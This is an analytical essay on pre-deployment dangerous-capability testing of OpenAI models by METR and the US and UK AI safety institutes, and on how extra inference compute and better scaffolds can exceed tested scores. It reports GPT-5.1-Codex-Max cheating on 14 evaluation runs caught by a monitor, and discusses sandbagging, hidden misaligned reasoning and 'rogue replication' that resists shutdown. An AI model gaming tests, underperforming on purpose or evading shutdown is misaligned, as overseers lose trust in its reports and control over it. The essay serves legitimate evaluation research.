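That calculation is an illustration, and it could be too generous. METR applies the label broadly and does not expect small changes to the scaffold to fix every case. An agent that gets past a formatting error may run into a real limitation a few steps later. But customers would have months to find fixes, and OpenAI could remove some of the failures by training the model on tools. METR therefore had good reason to expect improvement but could not reliably estimate how much.

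METR's ranking of the model changed little over the next two months. In February, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) ranked both o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet above DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 was therefore among the strongest models on METR's autonomy tasks, but not far ahead of all the others.

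### The joint American and British test

The American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 before its release. Both have since changed their names, the British one to the AI Security Institute. In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a process much like METR's, in which staff fixed problems on a practice set before running the full set. The staff then made more fixes and ran everything again.

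US AISI's main hacking test was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. The model had ten attempts at each challenge. An attempt failed if the agent had not submitted the flag after 100 messages, with one tool use per message. Across all attempts, o1 succeeded 34.5% of the time, and it solved 45% of the challenges at least once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the other models, with 29.8% and 35%.

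o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three that no other model did, all in cryptography. One of these, called Permuted, it solved in all ten attempts, while the four other models failed in all forty of theirs. Another it solved only once in ten, so a test with a single attempt would probably have missed it.

Cybench results depend heavily on how a tester runs the challenges. US AISI measured 25.8% for o1-preview in single attempts, but Epoch AI lists it at 10%. For the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures are 26.2% and 18%. US AISI had fixed bugs in some challenges and used its own agent, so the message limit may explain only part of the difference. But o1-preview's score was about 16 points higher in US AISI's test than in Epoch AI's, while Claude's was about 8 points higher, so the two models nearly tied in US AISI's test.

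US AISI also plotted how many attempts had succeeded after each number of messages, an early example of a capability curve. o1 was no quicker than the other models on challenges that needed few messages, but it kept solving more challenges after the others had begun to level off. US AISI stopped every attempt at 100 messages. The curve shows that this limit held o1 back more than the other models, but not how much further o1 would have gone without it.

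The number of messages is also only a rough measure of compute, because o1 could reason at length inside one message, while a model like GPT-4o would use far fewer tokens. In that respect, a limit of 100 messages favored o1 more than an equal token budget would have. The two institutes acknowledged that most of their comparisons did not control for cost, and that users can often improve a system's performance by letting it call the model more often.

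The two institutes also spent significantly less on each task than a person would have cost, and warned that their results might therefore understate what the models could achieve. An attacker willing to pay as much for an agent as for a human hacker could have spent considerably more on o1 than either institute did. In March, METR had asked for a budget of at least twice the human cost.

### What ten attempts could and could not show

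If every Cybench challenge had been equally hard for o1, with a 34.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the pass@k formula would give

1 − (1 − 0.345)^10 = 1 − 0.655^10 ≈ 98.5%

The real figure was 45%. The attempts were independent, but the challenges varied widely in difficulty. US AISI's results for each challenge show that o1 solved 13 of the 40 every time, five between one and four times, and 22 never. Repeated attempts made a difference only on those five, raising the number solved from an average of about 14 in a single pass through all the challenges to 18 in ten passes.

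US AISI added compute only by giving o1 more attempts at each challenge, and it limited each of the ten attempts to 100 messages. If a challenge took 150 messages, o1 would fail it no matter how many attempts it had. The 22 failures could therefore be a mixture of challenges that were too hard for o1 and challenges that were merely too long. This makes it less reassuring for testers than it first seems that ten times the compute brought only about four more solutions.

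None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges that took the first human team more than 75 minutes. Those challenges probably require both more steps and better ideas, so the human times do not settle which of the two the models lacked. The result for any single challenge is also fairly uncertain, because ten failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 26% per attempt.

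Repeated attempts raised scores much more on other parts of the joint test. The table compares Cybench with three groups of tasks that UK AISI ran, also ten times each. The last column shows what the formula would give if every task in the group had the same success rate.

| Tasks given to o1 | Number of tasks | Average success in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten | Formula, if all tasks were alike |
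|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | 40 | 34.5% | 45% | 98.5% |
| Repairing faulty Linux servers (harder set) | 8 | 35% | 88% | 98.7% |
| Answering questions with tools that may be faulty | 1,000 | 24% | 64% | 93.6% |
| Making a program keep working after the agent shuts down | 28 | 11% | 57% | 68.8% |

The first two rows start from almost the same average but end up 43 points apart, so a tester who knows only the success rate for single attempts knows very little about what a persistent user could do. Eight server tasks are a small sample, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. On most of the server tasks, o1 evidently had some chance of success each time, so trying again helped.

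The machine-learning test showed a similar gain. US AISI gave agents nine machine-learning systems to improve and scored them on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. o1 averaged 48% in a single attempt, about the same as the best of the other models. Taking the best of ten attempts raised its average to 81%, compared with 78% for o1-preview and 73% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margins of error overlap, so this does not prove that o1 was better, though all three had scored about the same after one attempt. An AI developer can usually measure which of ten attempts worked best, so the best-of-ten scores are closer to what a developer would get.

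Cost limited the biology test. On 33 questions about cloning DNA, o1 reached the level of human experts when US AISI took the most common of its 20 answers to each question. US AISI did not try the same method on a set of 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, because generating 20 answers to each would have cost too much. This is a small example of the worry about inference compute, since a tester has to pay for the extra compute across hundreds of questions and several models, while a user pays for it only on the one question that matters.

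### UK AISI's hacking results

UK AISI ran its own set of 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which its staff and outside experts had developed privately. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. At the lowest level, "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 90% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 failed one of these challenges in all ten attempts, although both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it in one attempt out of ten.

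The report gives two figures for o1 at the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", which requires the skills of somebody with one to three years of professional experience. In the opening summary, o1 solved 46% of these challenges, the same as Claude. In the detailed results, o1 solved 36% and Claude 46%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a shorter account of the same tests, also gives 36% for o1. Neither figure puts o1 ahead of Claude. With 13 challenges at this level, six successes would make 46%, but no whole number of successes makes 36%. Somebody may have copied the 36% from o1's result on apprentice-level challenges in finding vulnerabilities, which is the same figure. The 46% could equally be Claude's score in the wrong place.

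UK AISI declined to estimate a ceiling for o1's capabilities. It had tested only one type of agent and had not specialised it for individual tasks, although other researchers had published agent designs that might have got more out of the model. Solving every challenge would not have established a ceiling either, because most required only the two lowest levels of skill, two required an expert, and none required the skills of a state-backed team.

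NIST described o1 as largely on par with the other models, apart from the extra challenges in cryptography. The scores support this description. The two institutes found no sudden jump to a dangerous level, even with up to ten attempts per task. Anyone arguing that the tests badly understated o1's capabilities therefore has to rely on what longer runs or better agents might have added.

### The version that testers received

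The early version of o1 that the institutes received had problems calling tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they thought a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of their tests. They made no claims about any other version of o1.

Some of UK AISI's results suggest how serious these problems were. On the questions with potentially faulty tools, the o1 checkpoint succeeded in 24% of attempts, while the older o1-preview had succeeded in 73%. It seems unlikely that the newer model was so much worse at reasoning about tools. UK AISI did not identify the cause of the drop, but formatting errors are an obvious candidate. Over ten attempts, o1 reached 64%, still below the 73% that o1-preview achieved in one.

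OpenAI's own December results had the same weakness. o1 scored lower than o1-preview on some tests, which puzzled readers of the system card. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that OpenAI had run its risk tests on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. According to Roon, the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and OpenAI should have communicated this more clearly. He attributed the problem to the speed of progress, which required the company to write system cards more often.

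On several of the tests OpenAI used to rate o1's risk, the published scores came from a weaker model that was also called o1. The rating may still have been right. OpenAI again rated the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, which put it two levels below the rating that would have blocked release in those last two areas. But the September results had already shown that a late change to a model could add 16 points to its score on a hacking test, and the December card didn't give comparable scores for the two versions of o1, so readers couldn't judge how much they differed.

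A gap between versions is much easier to close than a gap in inference compute, because the developer has the final model and can rerun the same tests on it at a known price. OpenAI moved in this direction in January 2025, when its *o3-mini System Card* named two checkpoints of its next small reasoning model and explained which tests were run on each. Outside experts' attempts to misuse the model and two persuasion tests with human judges used a near-final checkpoint, and all the other tests used the launched model. OpenAI judged that the results from the near-final checkpoint still held because only small improvements in post-training separated the two.

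### o1 pro

In December 2024 OpenAI also began to offer o1 pro through a $200-a-month subscription. According to an online guide from VIPS, o1 pro spends additional inference compute on each response to answer hard questions more reliably. This made it a very good case for testing whether extra inference compute made o1 more dangerous, since OpenAI had already released a version that turned the compute into better answers.

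The published tests did not cover o1 pro. METR tested an earlier version of o1, and US AISI and UK AISI reported no results for o1 pro. OpenAI may have tested it internally, but the December card did not make clear whether any of its results applied to o1 pro. The AIME scores suggest that extra compute could considerably improve performance on mathematics problems, but they are little evidence of its effect on hacking or biology. The published results do not show whether o1 pro would have crossed a threshold that o1 did not.

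On December 11, thezvi asked OpenAI which parts of the card reflected the full o1 or o1 pro, and how it would handle such differences in future. OpenAI had not given him a substantive answer when he published his article two days later.

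## The argument over results that are only lower bounds, December 2024 to 2025

In a passage of the December system card that thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes, OpenAI itself called its o1 test results "a lower bound for potential risks". The company said it tried to test the "worst known case" by using custom training, scaffolds and prompts. But it warned that more prompting or fine-tuning, a different scaffold or "longer rollouts" might bring out behaviour that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers had seen. A rollout is one run of the model on a task, and longer rollouts use more inference compute.

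OpenAI proposed to handle this uncertainty by releasing models step by step and monitoring how people used them. thezvi replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. The OpenAI employee Roon seemed to see the purpose of the tests the same way, writing that OpenAI intended them more to "certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what the models could do.

thezvi was not especially worried about o1 itself. He would not have been surprised to learn that it deserved a Medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a High. He feared that the same mistakes could later lead OpenAI to rate a model Medium when it was really High. The company would then be selling a model that its own policy told it to hold back. It might also be unable to undo the mistake.

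Whether monitoring can make up for tests that understate risk depends on how much harm an error would do before anyone noticed it. OpenAI ran o1 on its own computers, so it could watch for misuse, suspend users and add filters. It had also rated o1's cybersecurity risk two levels below the level that would block release. Monitoring was a fair answer for o1, but it is a much weaker one for a model close to a threshold, where the first serious misuse might be a catastrophe.

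### Giving testers an advantage over users

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a claim that a model cannot do something is credible only if the testers tried at least as hard as users will after the release. It was hard to believe that the o1 tests met this standard. METR had only days with o1-preview, while users had months, and by December scaffolds such as AIDE had made o1-preview substantially better at coding. In METR's experience with earlier models, a little effort could fix about half of the failures it called spurious. If the same was true of o1, whose failures were about 70% spurious, roughly a third of all its failures had a cause that a user could remove fairly easily.

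A developer can instead give testers an advantage over users, such as a version of the model that never refuses, or permission to fine-tune it. Suppose testers train a model on tasks similar to a dangerous one, and it still fails the dangerous task. A user who can only write prompts and scaffolds could then succeed only by finding an improvement that the training had missed, which is less likely the better the training was. A larger token budget also gives testers an advantage. If a model fails with $10,000 of compute per task, a user with the same scaffold and $1,000 will probably fail too.

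This gives the developer a reasonable upper bound, though not a proven one, and only if the advantage matches the ways users might improve on the test. A version that never refuses reveals abilities that refusals would hide, but a tight token limit can still hide others. Fine-tuning can teach a model to call tools correctly without showing what it could do in a hundred attempts. The advantage also shrinks or disappears if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because users can then fine-tune the model too.

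OpenAI had given testers an advantage of this kind in its early biology tests, where experts worked with models it had not trained to refuse. Large advantages were rare, however, because a developer has to build and supervise the extra access, somebody has to pay for the compute, and every added week of testing delays the product. Outside testers of o1 were in some ways worse off than its later users, because they had a weaker checkpoint. OpenAI's own staff had probably begun using the model before the tests were complete, so even a perfect test at that point would have come too late to govern its use inside the company.

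In 2025 OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which uses extra compute for parallel reasoning, because it judged the results for the ordinary setting to be strong proxies. That inference is sound if the ordinary tests already allowed for many attempts, or if the model fell far short of the danger threshold. For a model that only narrowly missed the threshold, the extra compute could be enough to cross it.

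### Two scores for o3

OpenAI had already given a public demonstration of how large that difference could be. On December 20, 2024, it presented results for a preview of o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation that runs the benchmark tested the model at two levels of compute, at OpenAI's direction. These are the results on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish:

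| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The extra compute raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, roughly halving the failure rate. Only the lower score qualified for the public leaderboard, whose rules limited the cost of a run to $10,000. ARC Prize had promised to keep its main competition going until somebody reached 85% with an efficient, open-source system. If 85% had been a danger threshold, a tester would have approved the model at the lower compute setting but not at the higher one.

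Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the second setting gave o3 many more attempts at each puzzle, but not longer ones. The result is therefore good evidence about parallel compute but weak evidence about the "longer rollouts" in OpenAI's warning. The time per puzzle rose only about elevenfold while the compute rose 172-fold, presumably because many samples ran at the same time, so a user in a hurry could get most of the gain by paying for more compute rather than waiting longer.

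There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and it released a different version in April 2025. Visual puzzles are also very different from cyberattacks or laboratory work. Even at the higher setting, the tested version failed to solve about 9% of a larger public set, including puzzles that people find straightforward.

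The reported costs of o3's runs are less certain than its scores. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024), a blog post published on the day of the announcement, put the cost of the lower setting on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677. ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772. It had no official price for o3 in December and has since recalculated its costs twice, using the prices of o1-pro and then o3-pro. The 172-fold increase in compute is therefore a more reliable basis than the dollar figures for judging whether an attacker could afford the higher setting.

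### Where the ARC benchmarks stand now

In December 2024, ARC Prize expected o3 to score below 30% on its next set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. Two years later, the benchmark has largely been solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% in the results published on December 4, 2026. The best reached 91.25%, while the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. These systems are also cheap to run, since ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a compute limit for competition entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Because the teams built their systems for the contest, their scores are weaker evidence about general-purpose models than the o3 result was, but they do show that the first price of a capability can be a poor guide to its later price.

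ARC-AGI-3, which began in March 2026, puts agents into small games without telling them the rules or the goal. The same model can still get very different scores on it, though most of the difference now comes from the scaffold. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% with another that preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The second run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

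OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official scaffold. After OpenAI turned on the two settings that retain reasoning and condense the history, Sol completed all six levels. A tester who saw only the official result could reasonably have concluded that the game was far beyond Sol's abilities.

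More reasoning did not always cost more. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. ARC Prize explains that the model needed fewer actions when it reasoned more about each one, so it used fewer tokens overall. For tasks with many steps, the price of a single model call can therefore be a misleading guide to the cost of a stronger result.

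### Who could pay for the higher score

The main objection to this argument is that high inference budgets cost too much for most attackers. The o3 result seems to support it, since ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle and o3's higher setting cost roughly 900 times as much. An attacker who could hire a person instead would do so. But few people with the skills to make a biological weapon would do so for money, and asking them risks exposure. For an attacker who cannot hire an expert, the model's price matters only if it is more than they can pay.

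Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, considered in two essays how inference costs would affect different users. The earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gives the objection some support. If a model needs a great deal of inference compute, someone who steals its weights still has to pay for that compute. Running the model on the scale of a leading AI company would cost far more than the original developer spent on training it. Expensive inference therefore makes mass misuse less likely.

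Cost does less to prevent a narrow attack. Ord pointed out that someone could use far more compute than normal, such as 100,000 times as much, on a few important tasks. His later essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), applied this to people seeking information needed for chemical or biological weapons. Because they need high performance on only a few tasks, inference scaling makes more models good enough for them. They also pay for only those tasks, not for a tester's full set. The higher o3 setting cost $456,000 for the full set of 100 puzzles, but someone who needed only one would have paid $4,560.

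Ord also offered a rule of thumb for comparing inference with training, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute

By this rule, o3's 172-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 37-fold increase in training compute. A roughly 13-fold increase in inference compute, which is not much for an attacker with only one target, would use up Anthropic's original sixfold safety buffer. But Ord warned against relying too heavily on such formulas, because the benefits of inference depend so much on the task.

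The formula also leaves out plateaus, which Ord considered the main limit on this kind of misuse. Many techniques stopped improving beyond a certain amount of compute, and raising that limit took substantial research. Somebody who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might therefore waste most of it. Plateaus are a better reason for reassurance than cost, though developers were quickly raising the amount of compute that models could use. Ord noted that o3 had made use of about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. In October he wrote that gains often level off after compute increases by a few orders of magnitude.

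Ord's weapons example does not fit his account very well. He expected extra inference to help most with tasks whose solutions people can check objectively, such as some mathematics and programming. Instructions for making a pathogen are hard to check without a laboratory, so an attack on one valuable computer system is a more convincing example.

The cost objection also leaves out the developer. An AI company can run its own model at cost, on its own chips, before anyone outside has access. If the danger is that a model could automate AI research, the company is the user most likely to spend heavily on running it. A test limited to an ordinary customer's budget would understate that risk even if no criminal could ever afford the compute.

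### How quickly the price falls

People who worry about high-budget results often answer the cost objection by saying that today's expensive result will soon be cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) provides the best recent support for this. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. The higher o3 setting would cost about $27 per puzzle after two years, almost exactly the original price of the lower setting.

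This calculation assumes that dangerous tasks get cheaper at the same rate as the benchmarks, which nobody has established. Even the benchmarks differed, with costs falling 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and real work usually includes parts that benchmarks leave out.

It also assumes a steady decline, but the cost fell at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model had just reached a score for the first time, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, a newly demonstrated dangerous capability would become affordable even sooner than it would at the average rate.

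Other researchers have found much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved each year. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

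| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | What a $10,000 result costs a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, for a newly reached score | 75-fold | about $130 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | about $770 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is reached | 4.7-fold | about $2,100 |
| Zhu, adjusted for model quality | about 2-fold | about $4,800 |
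| Zhu, same model | about 10% | about $9,000 |
| Zhu, per completed task | none | $10,000 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tried to measure prices across the whole market. An attacker can choose the cheapest model that will do the job, so the estimates showing faster price declines are probably closer to what an attacker would experience. But the 13-fold figure is not very robust. Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate was originally a fall of 0.73 log points a year, and it moved by 0.49 when he left out benchmarks that models might have seen in training.

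The figure for the same model matters most for the argument about testing. By Zhu's measure, a model that has already passed its tests gets only about 10% cheaper each year, so most of the savings come from switching to newer models. Ord describes one way a newer model can provide such savings, in which a developer uses an expensive, inference-heavy model to produce good answers, then trains a new model to produce similar answers cheaply. The developer can test the new model before its release, and a test with an ordinary budget should then detect capabilities that previously took a very large budget to detect.

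Falling prices are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the old test understated the old model's risk. They are a better reason to run at least a few tests at budgets no attacker can afford yet, because the results can give early warning of what cheaper models may soon be able to do. This warning would be most useful if the next cheap model came from a developer that tested less carefully, or from one that published the model's weights, since a model with published weights can't be withdrawn if releasing it proves to be a mistake.

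## Higher token limits and the search for a plateau, 2025

A test budget is too small only if the model would have done better with a larger one, and METR could check this on its own tasks. It already knew that how an agent spends its time can change its score. In November 2024, METR had published RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making graphics-chip code run faster. It gave the same problems to 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

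An agent with eight hours can make one long attempt, or it can make sixteen half-hour attempts and keep the best result. METR found that agents scored higher when their time was split into short attempts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high.

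A tester who allowed only one long run would have understated what the agents could do, even with the same total time as several shorter runs. The agents of 2024 gained more from starting again than from carrying on, presumably because an agent that had started badly seldom recovered. People were much better at building on their earlier work. If later models learned to do the same, a limit on the length of a run would matter more.

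### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR used for most of its later checks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean for those who succeed. They get the same instructions as the agents and know little about the project beforehand, so somebody familiar with it would probably be faster. METR then runs the agent on every task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

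p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

where t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.82. With that value, the curve gives the model a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task. A model with a horizon of under three hours may therefore still complete a task that takes a person several days.

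The horizon describes an average single attempt. METR runs the agent six times on each task to estimate its success rate, rather than counting only the best run. The horizon therefore doesn't include the benefit METR had found with RE-Bench from splitting time across several attempts.

### From 2 million tokens to 32 million

METR allowed earlier models 2 million tokens per attempt. It raised the limit to 16 million for o3 in April 2025 and to 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, 64 times what its GPT-4 agents had received in early 2024. Time horizons grew over the same period, from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). This raises the question of how much of the growth came from the extra tokens.

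The last increase, from 16 million to 32 million tokens, allowed less than twice as much work. METR had to use an OpenAI interface without a setting for requesting several outputs at once, so its scaffold used more tokens for each action.

To see whether the token limit held a model back, METR recalculated the horizon as if each run had stopped earlier. It picked a lower token count, counted every run still unfinished at that point as a failure, and refitted the curve. Repeating this for many token counts shows how capability changes with the limit, using a single set of runs. METR ran this check on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max generally used its tokens productively, but the gains beyond 5 million per attempt were modest, with the last 27 million adding little.

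This method may slightly exaggerate the value of extra tokens. An agent told it has a large budget may work more slowly than it would under a tight one. Some models' scores also rose at the very end because METR's scaffold reminds agents to submit their solutions when they have almost run out of tokens, not because the extra tokens allowed more thinking.

The result is good evidence that METR's token limit did not distort its measurement, but weaker evidence about what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do outside the task suite. The suite has few tasks that take a person more than a day, which are the ones most likely to need a very large token budget. The check also covered only longer single runs in one scaffold, not repeated attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that success rates on hacking tasks kept rising with the budget.

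### Other ways the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result could be too low

METR's 95% confidence interval for the horizon was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in much the same way, so the comparison with GPT-5 is more reliable than either model's figure alone. METR also looked for specific reasons it might have underestimated the model.

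METR tried two other scaffolds, Codex (OpenAI's own software for coding agents) and a simple scaffold with "autocompaction", which condenses a long history so that the agent can keep working. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the estimated horizon with Codex was below one hour. METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, but differences in the tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

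Two failures to improve on METR's usual scaffold were reassuring about that choice, but they are weak evidence about the best scaffold somebody could build. METR had spent much less time refining the autocompaction scaffold than its usual one. In OpenAI's later work on ARC-AGI-3, condensing the history was one of two settings that together tripled the score.

METR then read many of the failed runs of an earlier checkpoint. Some failures seemed genuine, but others occurred because the task was ambiguous or assumed a tool that the agent lacked. METR identified seven such tasks and recalculated the horizon without them. An automated monitor had also flagged 27 of 385 runs for cheating, and human reviewers decided that the model had cheated in 14 of them. METR normally counts these as failures, but it also recalculated the horizon with a different treatment of cheating.

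| How METR calculated the 50% horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Best agent on each task, all tasks | about 10 h |
| Best agent on each task, without faulty tasks | 15 h 35 min |

The first four figures are for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing the faulty tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 28%, so those tasks had not hidden an unusual jump in ability. Even with both changes, METR considered the result far from concerning, though the upper end of the confidence interval was 17.4 hours.

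The last two figures are for an imaginary agent that matches whichever real agent did best on each task. METR calculated them to show that its task suite could still register a much longer horizon than it had measured. The figures are biased upwards because they reward luck and may include cheating, and METR thought nobody could build such an agent if it had only one attempt per task. But a user may have many attempts and several models to try. The gap between under three hours and ten hours roughly indicates how much a single-attempt measure could miss, even if only part of that gap is available in practice.

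METR also gave the model two large projects and scored the results by hand. One was a program for working out when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game. Each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, three of which were made by an early checkpoint. At a 16% success rate, ten attempts would all fail about 17% of the time, so these failures do not contradict the fitted curve. GPT-5 had also failed every attempt.

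### What OpenAI had to vouch for

An outside tester cannot know what tools and prompts a developer's own staff use. METR had this problem with o1, when OpenAI had not told it which tool formats the model had learned in training. In 2025 METR started asking the developer directly, using an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI first answered one for GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

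For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent the questions on November 5 and got answers to the most critical ones on November 10. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. It also said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. Other answers addressed whether the model might deliberately underperform. For example, OpenAI said it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its written chain of thought.

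These assurances address a weakness in outside testing, since the developer is best placed to know about a better scaffold. But a company that has not looked hard for improvements can truthfully say that it knows of none, and it does not have to list a technique that raises performance only moderately. METR did not verify the answers and assumed that they were true. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR said that it did not change any of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

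The schedule was again tight. On November 12 OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR collected its results after OpenAI's warning, except those it labelled as coming from an early checkpoint.

### A worst case six months ahead

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could soon cause a rapid intelligence explosion, for example by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also wanted to know whether they could soon be capable of "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and resists attempts to shut it down. Because both could happen inside a company before a release, METR based its safety margin on how capable OpenAI's models might be six months later, as well as on the capabilities of the model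 it was evaluating.

To calculate a worst case, METR resampled its data many times. From each sample, it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It then projected the horizon forward at the estimated growth rate, starting 60 days before the measurement because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally by then. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as the worst case. For April 2026, this was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

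That is about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would probably be unable to do either of the dangerous things. It would still fail more than half the time at projects such as setting up a system that runs language models and survives hardware failures. METR expected its 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, which would not make it very reliable for an agent that has to evade law enforcement.

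This margin allows for better models and measurement errors, but METR added no separate allowance for someone running the same model with far more compute. If better elicitation had doubled the horizons of all OpenAI's models, the growth rate would have stayed the same, but the worst case would have risen to almost 27 hours, well above METR's ceiling. METR's conclusion therefore depended on the plateau it had found at around 5 million tokens, and on OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no drastically better method. METR also excluded exceptional breakthroughs and unusually large increases in training compute, which the trend could not predict.

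### How the forecast compares with later measurements

Models approached the worst case quickly. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 METR published a time horizon for it of about 12 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

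Twelve hours is about 90% of METR's worst case for April, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so an Anthropic model could not strictly have exceeded it, but the speed of progress elsewhere shows that the margin was not too large. It was not obviously too small either. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If OpenAI's models had improved at that pace from the start of METR's projection, they would have reached between nine and eleven hours in April, still below the worst case.

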